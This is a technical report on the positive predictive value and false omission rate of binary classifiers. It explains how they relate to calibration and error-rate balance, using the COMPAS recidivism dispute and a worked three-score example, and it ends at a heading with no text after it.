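# Achievable pairs of positive predictive value and false omission rate, and why calibration and equal error rates conflict

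## What do PPV, FOR, calibration and error-rate balance measure?

A binary classifier labels each person positive or negative as a guess about something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, a borrower will repay a loan, or a patient has a disease. Courts, banks and hospitals apply classifiers to people from different social groups, and researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether the classifiers treat those groups equally. Equal treatment can mean that a label is equally trustworthy in every group, so that if 60% of the men labelled positive truly are positive, 60% of the women labelled positive are too. It can also mean that people with the same true outcome have the same risk of a wrong label, whatever their group. When the predicted property is more common in one group than in another, a classifier generally cannot meet both standards.

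Two numbers measure how trustworthy a classifier's labels are. The positive predictive value (PPV, written p) is the share of people labelled positive who are actually positive. The false omission rate (FOR, written q) is the share of people labelled negative who are actually positive. A useful classifier has a high PPV and a low FOR. The best achievable values depend on how common positives are in the group and how much the available information reveals about who is positive.

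### Four counts

Every quantity in this subject comes from one small table. Take a group and sort its members by the label they received and by what turned out to be true:

| | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly negative | true negatives (TN) | false positives (FP) |
| Truly positive | false negatives (FN) | true positives (TP) |

A well-known set of real counts comes from COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) treats a score of 5 or more as a positive label ("higher risk") and a new arrest within two years as the true outcome. "Truly positive" is therefore shorthand for being arrested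 again in that period, and arrest records don't perfectly reflect what people did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Six ratios follow from these counts:

| Quantity | Calculation | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
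| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (μ) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 59% | 35% |
| PPV (p) | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| FOR (q) | FN / (FN + TN) | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |

The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the predicted property, and the classifier's designer must take it as given. The selection rate is the share that the classifier labels positive, and the designer can change it by moving the cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR.

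PPV and FOR divide by the number of people who got a certain label, while FPR and FNR divide by the number who had a certain outcome. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse because their numerators overlap. For example, FOR and FNR both count the defendants who had a low-risk label and whom the police then arrested again, of whom 532 were Black and 461 were white. They made up 35% of the Black defendants labelled low risk and 29% of the white defendants labelled low risk, so FOR was higher for the Black group. But they made up 28% of the Black defendants with a new arrest and 48% of the white defendants with a new arrest, so FNR was higher for the white group.

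The two denominators suit different questions. A judge sees the label before the outcome is known, so the judge wants to know how likely a defendant marked "higher risk" is to reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care how often the tool marks such people "higher risk", which is the FPR. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe moving from one family of measures to the other as swapping the event and the condition in a conditional probability.

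They also warn that "positive" can refer to a good or a bad outcome. In recidivism prediction, the positive outcome is the bad one. In lending, some analysts count default as positive and others count repayment. Switching the convention swaps the FPR with the FNR and replaces the PPV with one minus the FOR, so two correct analyses of the same data can seem to disagree.

### The COMPAS dispute

A public dispute over the counts above drew attention to how these quantities constrain one another. In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* argued from error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had labeled 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

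Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, answered ProPublica with a 37-page critique. In *Response to ProPublica*, the web page introducing the critique, the company objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts those rates at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022), the company holds that a risk scale should be judged by whether PPV and FOR are equal across the two groups, rather than by error rates, and that COMPAS passes this test. Flores and colleagues, a separate group of academics, also defended COMPAS, arguing that each score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

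ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* said that the company was describing predictive values, whereas ProPublica's article had reported true and false positive rates. On this point the two sides were dividing the same counts by different totals. ProPublica also defended its cut-off, arguing that the disparity in false positive rates was starker if only scores of 8 and above counted as high risk. Black defendants without a new offence were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk, instead of nearly twice as likely. The ratio rose, but the gap shrank by about half, from 22 percentage points (45% against 23%) to 11 (16% against 5%).

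ProPublica's own table shows that 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with a higher score. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a higher-scored white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a higher-scored Black defendant. It based this on the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. That ratio measures how far a higher score should shift the estimated chance of reoffending from a group's base rate, and the two groups have different base rates.

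Northpointe's defence is also overstated, because at ProPublica's cut-off COMPAS comes close to equal PPV but misses equal FOR. The gaps of four percentage points in PPV and six in FOR are small compared with the gaps of about twenty points in the error rates. With samples of this size, the PPV gap is a little under two standard errors and could be chance, but the FOR gap is more than three standard errors.

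By the end of the year, several research groups had examined whether a different tool could have satisfied both sides. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported their conclusion that the disparity in errors follows from the way such tools work.

### Names for the two kinds of equality

Y is the true outcome (1 if positive), R is the classifier's label and A is the group. A classifier satisfies *sufficiency* if, for each label r, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same in every group a. Setting r = 1 gives equal PPV, and setting r = 0 gives equal FOR. A classifier satisfies *error-rate balance* if, for each outcome y, P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same in every group a. Setting y = 0 gives equal FPR, and setting y = 1 gives equal TPR and hence equal FNR. Swapping label and outcome turns each definition into the other. Error-rate balance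 is also called "equalized odds" or "separation".

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in this literature. The most confusing term for this report is "predictive parity". Chouldechova uses it for equal PPV alone, as do Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use it for equal PPV and equal FOR together, and mention in a footnote that others do not. At ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS can reasonably be said to satisfy predictive parity in the first sense but not in the second. Below, *PPV parity* means equal PPV, whether or not FOR is equal, and *sufficiency* means that both are equal. Symbols vary too. Chouldechova writes p for the base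 rate, whereas this report uses π for the base rate and p for the PPV.

### Scores and calibration

Most classifiers start from a score, a number for how likely a person is to be positive, and use a cut-off to turn it into a label. The ten COMPAS grades are a score, and ProPublica applied a cut-off to them to get the label "higher risk".

A score is *calibrated within groups* if, in every group, a fraction s of the people given score s are truly positive. For example, 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 are positive, and so are 70% of the men with that score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to want calibration. Without it, equal scores mean different risks in different groups, so a decision-maker who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because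 of their group.

Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the slightly weaker condition that each score corresponds to the same rate of positives in both groups, whatever that rate is. This is sufficiency applied to a score instead of a label. A COMPAS score of 7 can meet this condition without meaning a 70% chance, or any other stated chance. Barocas and colleagues prove that the difference is only in how the scores are labelled. If a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each value with the share of positives among the people who have it produces a score that is calibrated within groups. The same conversion works for every group because that share is the same in each.

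Calibrated scores do not necessarily distinguish between people. If every member of a group with a base rate of 0.54 receives a score of 0.54, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the members apart. A calibrated score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score have the outcome, but it does not show which ones.

Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard random forest to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness constraint. The scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This generally works only if the model can tell, directly or from other features, which group a person belongs to. Even with that condition, calibrated scores are a reasonable starting point for theory. A yes/no label made by thresholding a calibrated score may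 or may not also satisfy sufficiency.

### A running example

As an example, each member of two equal-sized groups, H and L, receives a score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so multiplying a score by the share of the group that has it gives the share of the group that is truly positive and has that score.

| Score | Share of H | Positives in H | Share of L | Positives in L |
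| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

The base rate of H is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.54, and that of L is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.38, close to the 51% and 39% in Broward County. A person with a score of 0.9 has the same chance of being positive in either group. The groups differ only in the share of members with each score. The share with the highest score is twice as large in H as in L, and half of L has the lowest score.

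Turning these scores into yes/no labels gives a pair of PPV and FOR values for each group, H and L. Which pairs can each group achieve? Can H and L have the same pair, and if they do, what happens to their false positive and false negative rates?

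## Which pairs of PPV and FOR can a classifier reach in one group?

Group H has a base rate of 0.54. A classifier that uses only the score is defined by the share of people it labels positive at each score value. With an ordinary cut-off, each share is 0 or 1. If a share is between 0 and 1, the people who get the positive label are chosen by lottery. Benger and Ligett work out every pair of PPV and FOR that classifiers of either kind can produce for a single group. They call these pairs feasible, and the set of all of them is the group's feasible region.

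The lottery must use no information about a person except the score. A rule that also used, say, a defendant's new job could separate people better than the score does and reach pairs outside the region. The rule must also label at least one person positive and at least one negative, because PPV is undefined if nobody is labeled positive and FOR is undefined if everybody is.

### The base rate links PPV, FOR and the selection rate

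A share μ of the group has a positive label, and a fraction p of those people are truly positive. The remaining share, 1 − μ, has a negative label, and a fraction q of those people are truly positive. Together these two sets contain every true positive in the group, so

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

This equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any labels, including those from a badly calibrated score. For the Black defendants in ProPublica's counts, μ is 0.588, p is 0.630 and q is 0.350. So μp is 0.370 and (1 − μ)q is 0.144, and they add up to the base rate of 0.514.

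Given π, any two of μ, p and q determine the third. Baumann and colleagues write the identity as q = (π − μp)/(1 − μ), which gives the FOR from the PPV and the selection rate. The same numbers also determine the share of the group with each outcome. True positives make up μp of the group, false positives μ(1 − p), false negatives (1 − μ)q and true negatives (1 − μ)(1 − q).

Now plot PPV on the horizontal axis and FOR on the vertical axis. Rearranging the identity gives

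q − π = −[μ/(1 − μ)] × (p − π).

For a fixed selection rate, this is a straight line through the point (π, π) with slope −μ/(1 − μ). Every rule that labels 40% of H positive gives a pair on the line through (0.54, 0.54) with slope −2/3. For rules that label 70% positive, the slope is −7/3. At a low selection rate the line is nearly flat, so PPV can rise a lot while FOR hardly falls, because removing a few people from a large set barely changes the make-up of those who remain. The reverse holds at a high selection rate, where the line is steep and FOR can fall a lot with little rise in PPV.

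The identity makes the base rate π a weighted average of p and q, with both weights above zero. So either p and q both equal π, and the labels carry no information about the outcome, or one is above π and the other below. Benger and Ligett assume that PPV is the higher one, because if it were lower, swapping the two labels would make it higher. Every informative rule therefore has q < π < p. In the plot for H, all the informative pairs lie below and to the right of (0.54, 0.54).

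Baumann and colleagues treat a positive label as a decision, such as granting a loan, with its own gains and losses. They therefore don't swap labels, and their version of the plot also covers PPVs below the base rate.

### PPV and FOR as average scores

The results so far don't depend on the quality of the score, but the next ones require it to be calibrated within groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that, with such a score, a group's base rate is its average score, its PPV is the average score of the people labelled positive, and its FOR is the average score of the people labelled negative. The proof assumes that the lottery ignores who is truly positive, so that among people with a score of 0.5, for example, those who get the positive label are truly positive exactly as often as those who don't.

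Designing a classifier then amounts to dividing the group into two piles. The PPV is the average score of the pile classified as positive, and the FOR is the average score of the pile classified as negative. An average can't exceed the largest value or fall below the smallest, so in H no rule has a PPV above 0.9 or a FOR below 0.1. If every member of H had the score 0.54, the only achievable pair would be (0.54, 0.54).

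Real scores are only approximately calibrated, but this causes limited error in PPV and FOR. Suppose that at every score value the true rate of positives is within ε of the score. Benger and Ligett show that the actual PPV is then within ε of the average score among cases classified as positive, and the actual FOR is within ε of the average score among cases classified as negative. For example, if no score is off by more than 0.02, the PPV that a designer calculates from the scores is off by at most 0.02.

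### The best pair at a given selection rate

Suppose a designer must label exactly 55% of H positive and wants the highest possible PPV. The designer can assign positive labels in order of score, starting with the highest. Everyone with a score of 0.9 gets a positive label, which covers 40% of the group. The other 15% must come from the people with a score of 0.5, who make up 30% of the group, so the designer picks half of them at random. The PPV is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5)/0.55, or about 0.79. The remaining people, half of those with a score of 0.5 and everyone with a score of 0.1, are labeled negative. Their average score is the FOR, about 0.23.

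A swapping argument shows that no rule does better than a soft threshold with the same selection rate. Suppose a rule labels some people positive while leaving some people with a higher score negative. Swapping the labels of equal numbers of them, a share δ of the group each way, keeps the selection rate the same and raises the PPV by δ times the difference in scores, divided by the selection rate μ. For example, a rule that labels H's 0.9 and 0.1 scores positive has a selection rate of 0.7 and a PPV of 0.557. Swapping all the 0.1 scores for the 0.5 scores, 30% of the group each way, adds 0.3 × 0.4/0.7, or 0.171, and brings the PPV to 0.729. Such swaps are impossible only when the rule is a soft threshold, which labels everyone above some cut-off positive and everyone below it negative, so that only people exactly at the cut-off can have different labels from one another.

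In formulas, let the scores in descending order be s₁ > s₂ > … > sₘ, let wᵢ be the share of the group with score sᵢ, and let xᵢ be the probability that the rule labels a person with score sᵢ positive. The designer chooses the xᵢ, each between 0 and 1, and

μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ,  p = (1/μ) Σ sᵢwᵢxᵢ.

With μ fixed, maximising p means maximising Σ sᵢwᵢxᵢ subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = μ. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a container of limited capacity with materials that come in limited amounts and can be divided at will. Here the capacity is μ, the available amount of material i is wᵢ, and its value per unit is sᵢ. The best packing is greedy: use up the most valuable material, then the next, and take only part of the last one. Benger and Ligett take this solution from Dantzig (1957), in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, and it gives their theorem. Let k be the first position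 at which the running total w₁ + … + wₖ reaches μ. The highest PPV at selection rate μ comes from the rule

- xᵢ = 1 for i < k,
- xₖ = (μ − w₁ − … − wₖ₋₁)/wₖ,
- xᵢ = 0 for i > k.

For H at μ = 0.55, k = 2 and x₂ = (0.55 − 0.4)/0.3 = 0.5, as before. The soft threshold is an ordinary cut-off, with no lottery, exactly when μ equals one of the running totals, which for H are 0.4 and 0.7.

The theorem also covers FOR. Since q = (π − μp)/(1 − μ), raising p at a fixed μ lowers q, so the rule with the highest PPV also has the lowest FOR. A designer therefore faces a trade-off between the two only when the selection rate can change. For example, raising the selection rate in H from 40% to 70% improves the FOR from 0.30 to 0.10 but worsens the PPV from 0.90 to 0.73.

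Before this theorem, Canetti and colleagues defined soft thresholds, which randomise at the cut-off, and used them to look for equal PPVs across groups. Baumann and colleagues found the same boundary for scores that vary continuously by fixing the PPV at a value above the base rate and asking which rule selects the most people. That rule is also a cut-off, because adding people in descending order of score can only lower the average score of those selected, and the designer can continue until that average reaches the required PPV.

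### Mixing in a coin

A soft threshold gives the far end of the line for each selection rate. The pairs between that end and (π, π) are feasible too, and a different lottery reaches them. Take any rule R with selection rate μ and pair (p, q). For each person, follow R with probability η. Otherwise ignore the score and flip a biased coin that gives a positive label with probability μ. A person with score sᵢ now has a probability of ηxᵢ + (1 − η)μ of a positive label. The overall selection rate is still μ, and the new PPV is

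(1/μ) Σ sᵢwᵢ[ηxᵢ + (1 − η)μ] = ηp + (1 − η)π,

because Σ sᵢwᵢ is the base rate. The selection rate hasn't changed, so the new pair lies on the same line as the old one, and the new FOR must be ηq + (1 − η)π. Lowering η from 1 to 0 slides the pair along the line from (p, q) to (π, π).

The formula holds because the coin labels a random sample of the group positive, and does so at the same rate as R. A fraction π of the people it labels positive are therefore truly positive, and a fraction η of all positive labels come from R, with the rest from the coin. The negative labels are split between R and the coin in the same proportions. If the coin had any other bias, the proportions would differ between positive and negative labels, and the pair would not lie on the line.

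The feasible region therefore consists of one line segment for each selection rate between 0 and 1, running from (π, π) to the pair that the soft threshold reaches at that rate. The region is star-convex, which means that it contains a point, here (π, π), that can be joined to any other point of the region by a straight segment that stays inside the region.

The region is usually not convex, however, because a segment between two other feasible pairs can pass outside it. In H, labelling only the 0.9 scores positive gives (0.90, 0.30), and labelling the 0.9 and 0.5 scores positive gives (0.729, 0.10). Their midpoint, (0.814, 0.20), is not feasible. By the base-rate identity, a rule with that pair would have a selection rate of 0.553, and the highest possible PPV at that rate is 0.789.

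Tossing a fair coin for each person to decide which of the two rules to apply gives (0.791, 0.233), which has a lower PPV and a higher FOR than the midpoint of the two rules' pairs. The rule with the higher selection rate assigns more of the positive labels, so it has more weight in the mixture's PPV, and in this case it has the lower PPV. The rule with the lower selection rate assigns more of the negative labels, so it has more weight in the mixture's FOR, and it has the higher FOR.

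Unlike its PPV and FOR, a mixture's error rates are the averages of the two rules' rates, weighted by how often each rule is used. This is because error rates divide by the number of people who are truly positive or truly negative, which no rule can change. The fair-coin mixture has a true positive rate of 0.806 and a false positive rate of 0.25, both halfway between the rates of the two rules. The set of achievable error rates is therefore convex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes this set as the region above the diagonal and under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. When several groups must share the same error rates, the feasible set is the overlap of their regions.

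### Reaching a chosen pair

The soft threshold and the coin together can reach any feasible pair. Suppose the target in H is a PPV of 0.70 and a FOR of 0.25. Labelling the 0.9 and 0.5 scores positive does better on both measures, so nobody would choose this pair for H alone, but it is useful when H has to match another group that can't do as well.

Start with the selection rate, which the base-rate identity fixes at

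μ = (π − q)/(p − q) = (0.54 − 0.25)/(0.70 − 0.25) = 0.644.

Next, we find the soft threshold with that selection rate, 0.644. It labels everyone with a score of 0.9 positive, which is 0.4 of the group. The remaining 0.244 comes from people with a score of 0.5, who make up 0.3 of the group, so the rule labels 81% of them positive. Its PPV is 0.748 and its FOR is 0.163.

The soft threshold does better than the target, so the last step is to mix in random labels. The target PPV is 0.16 above the base rate and the soft threshold's PPV is 0.208 above it, so η = 0.16/0.208, or about 0.77. The classifier follows the soft threshold 77% of the time and otherwise labels people positive at random with probability 0.644. In a group of 1,000 people, it labels about 644 positive, of whom 451 truly are, so the PPV is 451/644, or 0.70. The other 356 people include 89 positives, so the FOR is 89/356, or 0.25.

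The recipe also shows when a target is impossible. For example, a PPV of 0.85 with a FOR of 0.15 would require a selection rate of 0.557, but the soft threshold's PPV at that rate is only 0.787. The calculation then gives η = 1.25, which is impossible because η is a probability.

Many other rules reach the same target, as Baumann and colleagues note. They suggest taking a cut-off rule with the target PPV and withholding some of its positive labels at random. In H, a soft threshold that labels positive everyone with a score of 0.9 or 0.5, and one in nine people with a score of 0.1, has a PPV of 0.70 and a FOR of 0.10. Withholding 12% of its positive labels at random leaves the average score in the positive pile unchanged, so the PPV stays at 0.70. It also moves some relatively high scorers into the negative pile, which raises the FOR to 0.25. In the plot, the pair moves straight up instead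 of along a line towards (π, π). A designer could also label everyone with a score of 0.9 positive and solve for the probabilities of a positive label at 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows the share of people at each score that each of the three rules labels positive.

| Rule for the target (0.70, 0.25) | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft threshold diluted with a coin | 92% | 78% | 15% |
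| Cut-off with some positive labels withheld | 88% | 88% | 10% |
| Everyone at 0.9 labelled positive | 100% | 56% | 26% |

All three rules have the same selection rate, PPV and FOR, so they produce the same four counts and the same error rates. They differ in which people they misclassify. The first rule denies the positive label to 8% of the people with a score of 0.9, while the last gives it to all of them. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention*, instead choose between rules by minimising the expected number of interventions. They start from an existing classifier, use its ROC curves to help pick target error rates, and reach those targets by randomising among several cut-offs in each group.

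Each of these rules labels some people with a score of 0.1 positive and some people with a score of 0.5 negative. Any rule that reaches a pair strictly inside the region must likewise label some people positive while labeling others with higher scores negative. By the swapping argument, a rule that never does this is a soft threshold, and soft thresholds reach only the ends of the lines.

### What a designer loses without randomness

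Without lotteries, the designer must give everyone with a given score the same label, positive or negative. Three score values allow eight such rules. Two of them give the whole group one label, which leaves six.

| Scores labelled positive in H | Selection rate | PPV | FOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
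| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The last three rows are the first three with the labels swapped, so only three different pairs have a PPV above the FOR. Two come from ordinary cut-offs. The third comes from an odd rule that labels the highest and lowest scores positive, and it is barely better than a coin flip. Without randomness, the region shrinks to these three points, which don't include the target (0.70, 0.25). Two groups with different score distributions would then share a point only by coincidence.

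Deterministic rules can reach more pairs when the score takes more values. Ten score values, as in COMPAS, allow 1,022 non-constant deterministic rules, though only nine of them are cut-offs. If the score varies continuously, hardly anyone sits exactly at the cut-off, and Canetti and colleagues note that a deterministic threshold then works about as well as a soft one. Pairs inside the region no longer require randomization either, because a designer can adjust the average score of the people classified as positive by choosing which narrow bands of scores to include. Canetti and colleagues nevertheless work with a finite set of scores because tools such as COMPAS produce such scores.

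## What shape is the boundary, and how do base rates and score quality move it?

As the selection rate in H rises from just above 0 to just below 1, the soft threshold's pair of PPV and FOR moves along the outer edge of the feasible region. It starts near (0.90, 0.54), where the rule gives a positive label to only a few people, all with a score of 0.9. It ends near (0.54, 0.10), where almost everybody gets a positive label. The path has three pieces, one for each possible cut-off score.

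### A formula for each piece

Suppose the cut-off sits at the score sₖ. The positive pile then contains everyone with a higher score and some of the people at sₖ. To find the pile's average score, credit each person in it with sₖ, then add the amount by which the higher scorers exceed sₖ. As a share of the whole group, that surplus is

cₖ = w₁(s₁ − sₖ) + … + wₖ₋₁(sₖ₋₁ − sₖ).

The pile makes up a share μ of the group, so the best PPV at that selection rate is

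p*(μ) = sₖ + cₖ/μ.

While the cut-off stays at sₖ, raising μ adds only people who score exactly sₖ and so add no surplus. The PPV therefore falls towards sₖ as μ grows. In H, c₁ is 0 because nobody scores above 0.9, c₂ is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16, and c₃ is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.44.

To draw the boundary we need the FOR as a function of the PPV. For k > 1, solving the last equation for the selection rate gives μ = cₖ/(p − sₖ). Putting this into the base-rate identity, q = (π − μp)/(1 − μ), and multiplying top and bottom by p − sₖ gives the formula of Benger and Ligett:

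q(p) = ((π − cₖ)p − sₖπ)/(p − sₖ − cₖ).

For example, if a designer wants a PPV of 0.80 in H, the cut-off must be 0.5. The selection rate is then 0.16/0.30, or 53%, and the lowest possible FOR is (0.38 × 0.80 − 0.27)/(0.80 − 0.66), or 0.243.

The pieces of the curve for the highest and lowest scores are straight lines, and all the pieces between them are arcs of hyperbolas. When the cut-off is at the highest score, c₁ = 0 and the PPV equals s₁ whatever the selection rate. Labelling more of the top scorers positive therefore lowers only the FOR, so this piece is vertical. When the cut-off is at the lowest score, sₘ, the surplus cₘ equals π − sₘ and the formula reduces to q = sₘ. Everyone labelled negative has the lowest score, so this piece is horizontal.

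| Score at the cut-off | Group H | Group L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (vertical piece) | p = 0.90, q falls from 0.54 to 0.30 | p = 0.90, q falls from 0.38 to 0.25 |
| *breakpoint* | (0.90, 0.30) | (0.90, 0.25) |
| 0.5 (arc) | q = (0.38p − 0.27)/(p − 0.66) | q = (0.30p − 0.19)/(p − 0.58) |
| *breakpoint* | (0.729, 0.10) | (0.66, 0.10) |
| 0.1 (flat piece) | q = 0.10, p falls from 0.729 to 0.54 | q = 0.10, p falls from 0.66 to 0.38 |

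L's arc comes from c₂ = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The pieces meet at the breakpoints, where the rule is a threshold with no lottery. At the k-th breakpoint, the PPV is the average of the top k scores, weighted by how many people have each score, and the FOR is the same weighted average of the remaining scores. A score with m values has m − 1 breakpoints and m − 2 arcs, so the boundary for a score with two values is two straight lines that meet at one corner.

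The region excludes the outer ends of the straight pieces, (s₁, π) and (π, sₘ), because a rule at either point would have to label nobody or everybody positive.

### Corners and arcs

A designer faces no trade-off on the vertical and flat pieces, because moving down the vertical piece lowers the FOR without changing the PPV, and moving right along the flat piece raises the PPV without changing the FOR. In H and L, the designer therefore only has to choose among points on the arc, including its two ends.

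The slope of an arc is the price of PPV in terms of FOR. Move a small share ε of the group, all with the cut-off score t, from the positive pile to the negative one. The PPV rises by about ε(p − t)/μ, and the FOR rises by about ε(t − q)/(1 − μ). Dividing the second change by the first gives

dq/dp = μ(t − q)/((1 − μ)(p − t)).

At the lower end of H's arc, the slope is about 4.1, so raising the PPV by one percentage point raises the FOR by about four points. At the upper end, the slope is a third. It is never negative, because the cut-off score always lies between the two averages.

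Each arc gets less steep towards the right, so it bows inwards, towards (π, π), which makes the region non-convex. At a breakpoint, the cut-off jumps to a higher score, the slope jumps up, and the boundary has a corner pointing outwards. With several scores, the boundary looks scalloped, with the plain thresholds at the tips.

A designer who trades PPV against FOR at a fixed rate always does at least as well at a tip as on an arc, so needs no lottery. Shiu and Gatsonis (2008), in *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, drew the same curve for medical tests, with the axes swapped, and ranked cut-offs by their distance from perfect prediction, (1 − PPV) + FOR. By that measure, the best cut-off differs between the two groups, even though the scores mean the same thing in both. For H it is 0.5, with a distance of 0.37, compared with 0.40 at a cut-off of 0.9. For L it is 0.9,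 with a distance of 0.35, compared with 0.44 at a cut-off of 0.5.

The scallops shrink as the number of score values grows. Benger and Ligett plot the boundaries for FICO credit scores divided into 200 bins, and the curves for white and Black borrowers look almost smooth. Their curves for COMPAS, which has ten grades, have visible gaps between consecutive thresholds.

### What a different base rate does

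The base rate π sets the corner (π, π), from which the region extends down and to the right. H's region fits inside the rectangle with opposite corners at (0.54, 0.54) and (0.90, 0.10), and L's fits inside the one with corners at (0.38, 0.38) and (0.90, 0.10). A change in the base rate affects the boundary differently depending on what else is held constant.

Medical statisticians usually hold a test's error rates fixed and vary how common the disease is. They call the base rate "prevalence", the TPR "sensitivity" and one minus the FPR "specificity". Bayes' rule then gives

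PPV = TPR × π/(TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

FOR = FNR × π/(FNR × π + (1 − FPR) × (1 − π)).

A test with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has a PPV of 0.80 and a FOR of 0.20 when half the population has the disease. When a fifth has it, the PPV drops to 0.50 and the FOR to 0.06. When the disease is more common, a positive result is more trustworthy and a negative result is less so, and the test's point in the plot moves up and to the right.

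Predictive values can change drastically when a disease is rare. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for developers of diagnostic tests, considers a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in two populations of 1,000 people. At a prevalence of 50%, the test finds 450 of the 500 sick people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 healthy ones, so the PPV is 82%. At a prevalence of 5%, it finds 45 of the 50 sick people but wrongly flags 190 of the 950 healthy ones, so the PPV is only 19%. The FOR falls from 11% to less than 1%. The guide warns developers not to compare two tests by their predictive values unless both were used in populations with the same prevalence.

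The arithmetic is simpler in odds, where a probability x becomes x/(1 − x). Dividing the chance of a positive by the chance of a negative cancels the denominators in Bayes' rule:

p/(1 − p) = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1 − π),

q/(1 − q) = (FNR/(1 − FPR)) × π/(1 − π).

The bracketed factors are the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result, and depend only on the error rates. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar test for diabetes with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which has likelihood ratios of 12 and 0.42. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds of diabetes before testing are 0.11. A positive result raises the odds to 1.33, a probability of 0.57, and a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.05.

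Plotting PPV and FOR against the base rate for one fixed test gives two curves that meet at base rates of 0 and 1 and separate in between. Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, reads the gap between PPV and FOR from this "leaf plot". For the test with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the gap is 0.60 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.44 at a base rate of 0.2. So even if its error rates stay the same, a test's predictive values separate people less well as the condition becomes rare.

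A test's error rates can change when the population changes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites pooled results in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. If the larger figure held from 5% to 50%, the specificity of the test in the developers' guide would drop from 80% to about 58%, and its PPV at the higher prevalence would be 68% instead of 82%. PPV would still rise with prevalence, but by less than the formula predicts. Test performance can also vary with patients' characteristics. In one study of an exercise test for heart disease, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

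The running example holds the meaning of each score fixed across H and L, and their error rates at a given cut-off differ. If H's test kept H's error rates in a population with L's base rate of 0.38, the breakpoints would move to (0.82, 0.18) and (0.58, 0.05). The three scores would also lose their calibration, since people with a score of 0.9 would be positive only 82% of the time. To restore calibration, a designer would have to relabel the scores 0.82, 0.34 and 0.05.

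The scores stay calibrated in L, so the vertical piece stays at a PPV of 0.90 and the flat piece at an FOR of 0.10, as in H. Only the corner (π, π), the breakpoints and the arc move. From H to L, the FOR at the higher cut-off falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the PPV at the lower cut-off falls from 0.73 to 0.66. The arcs of H and L cross between those cut-offs, so neither group's region contains the other's.

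### The same boundary as a ROC curve

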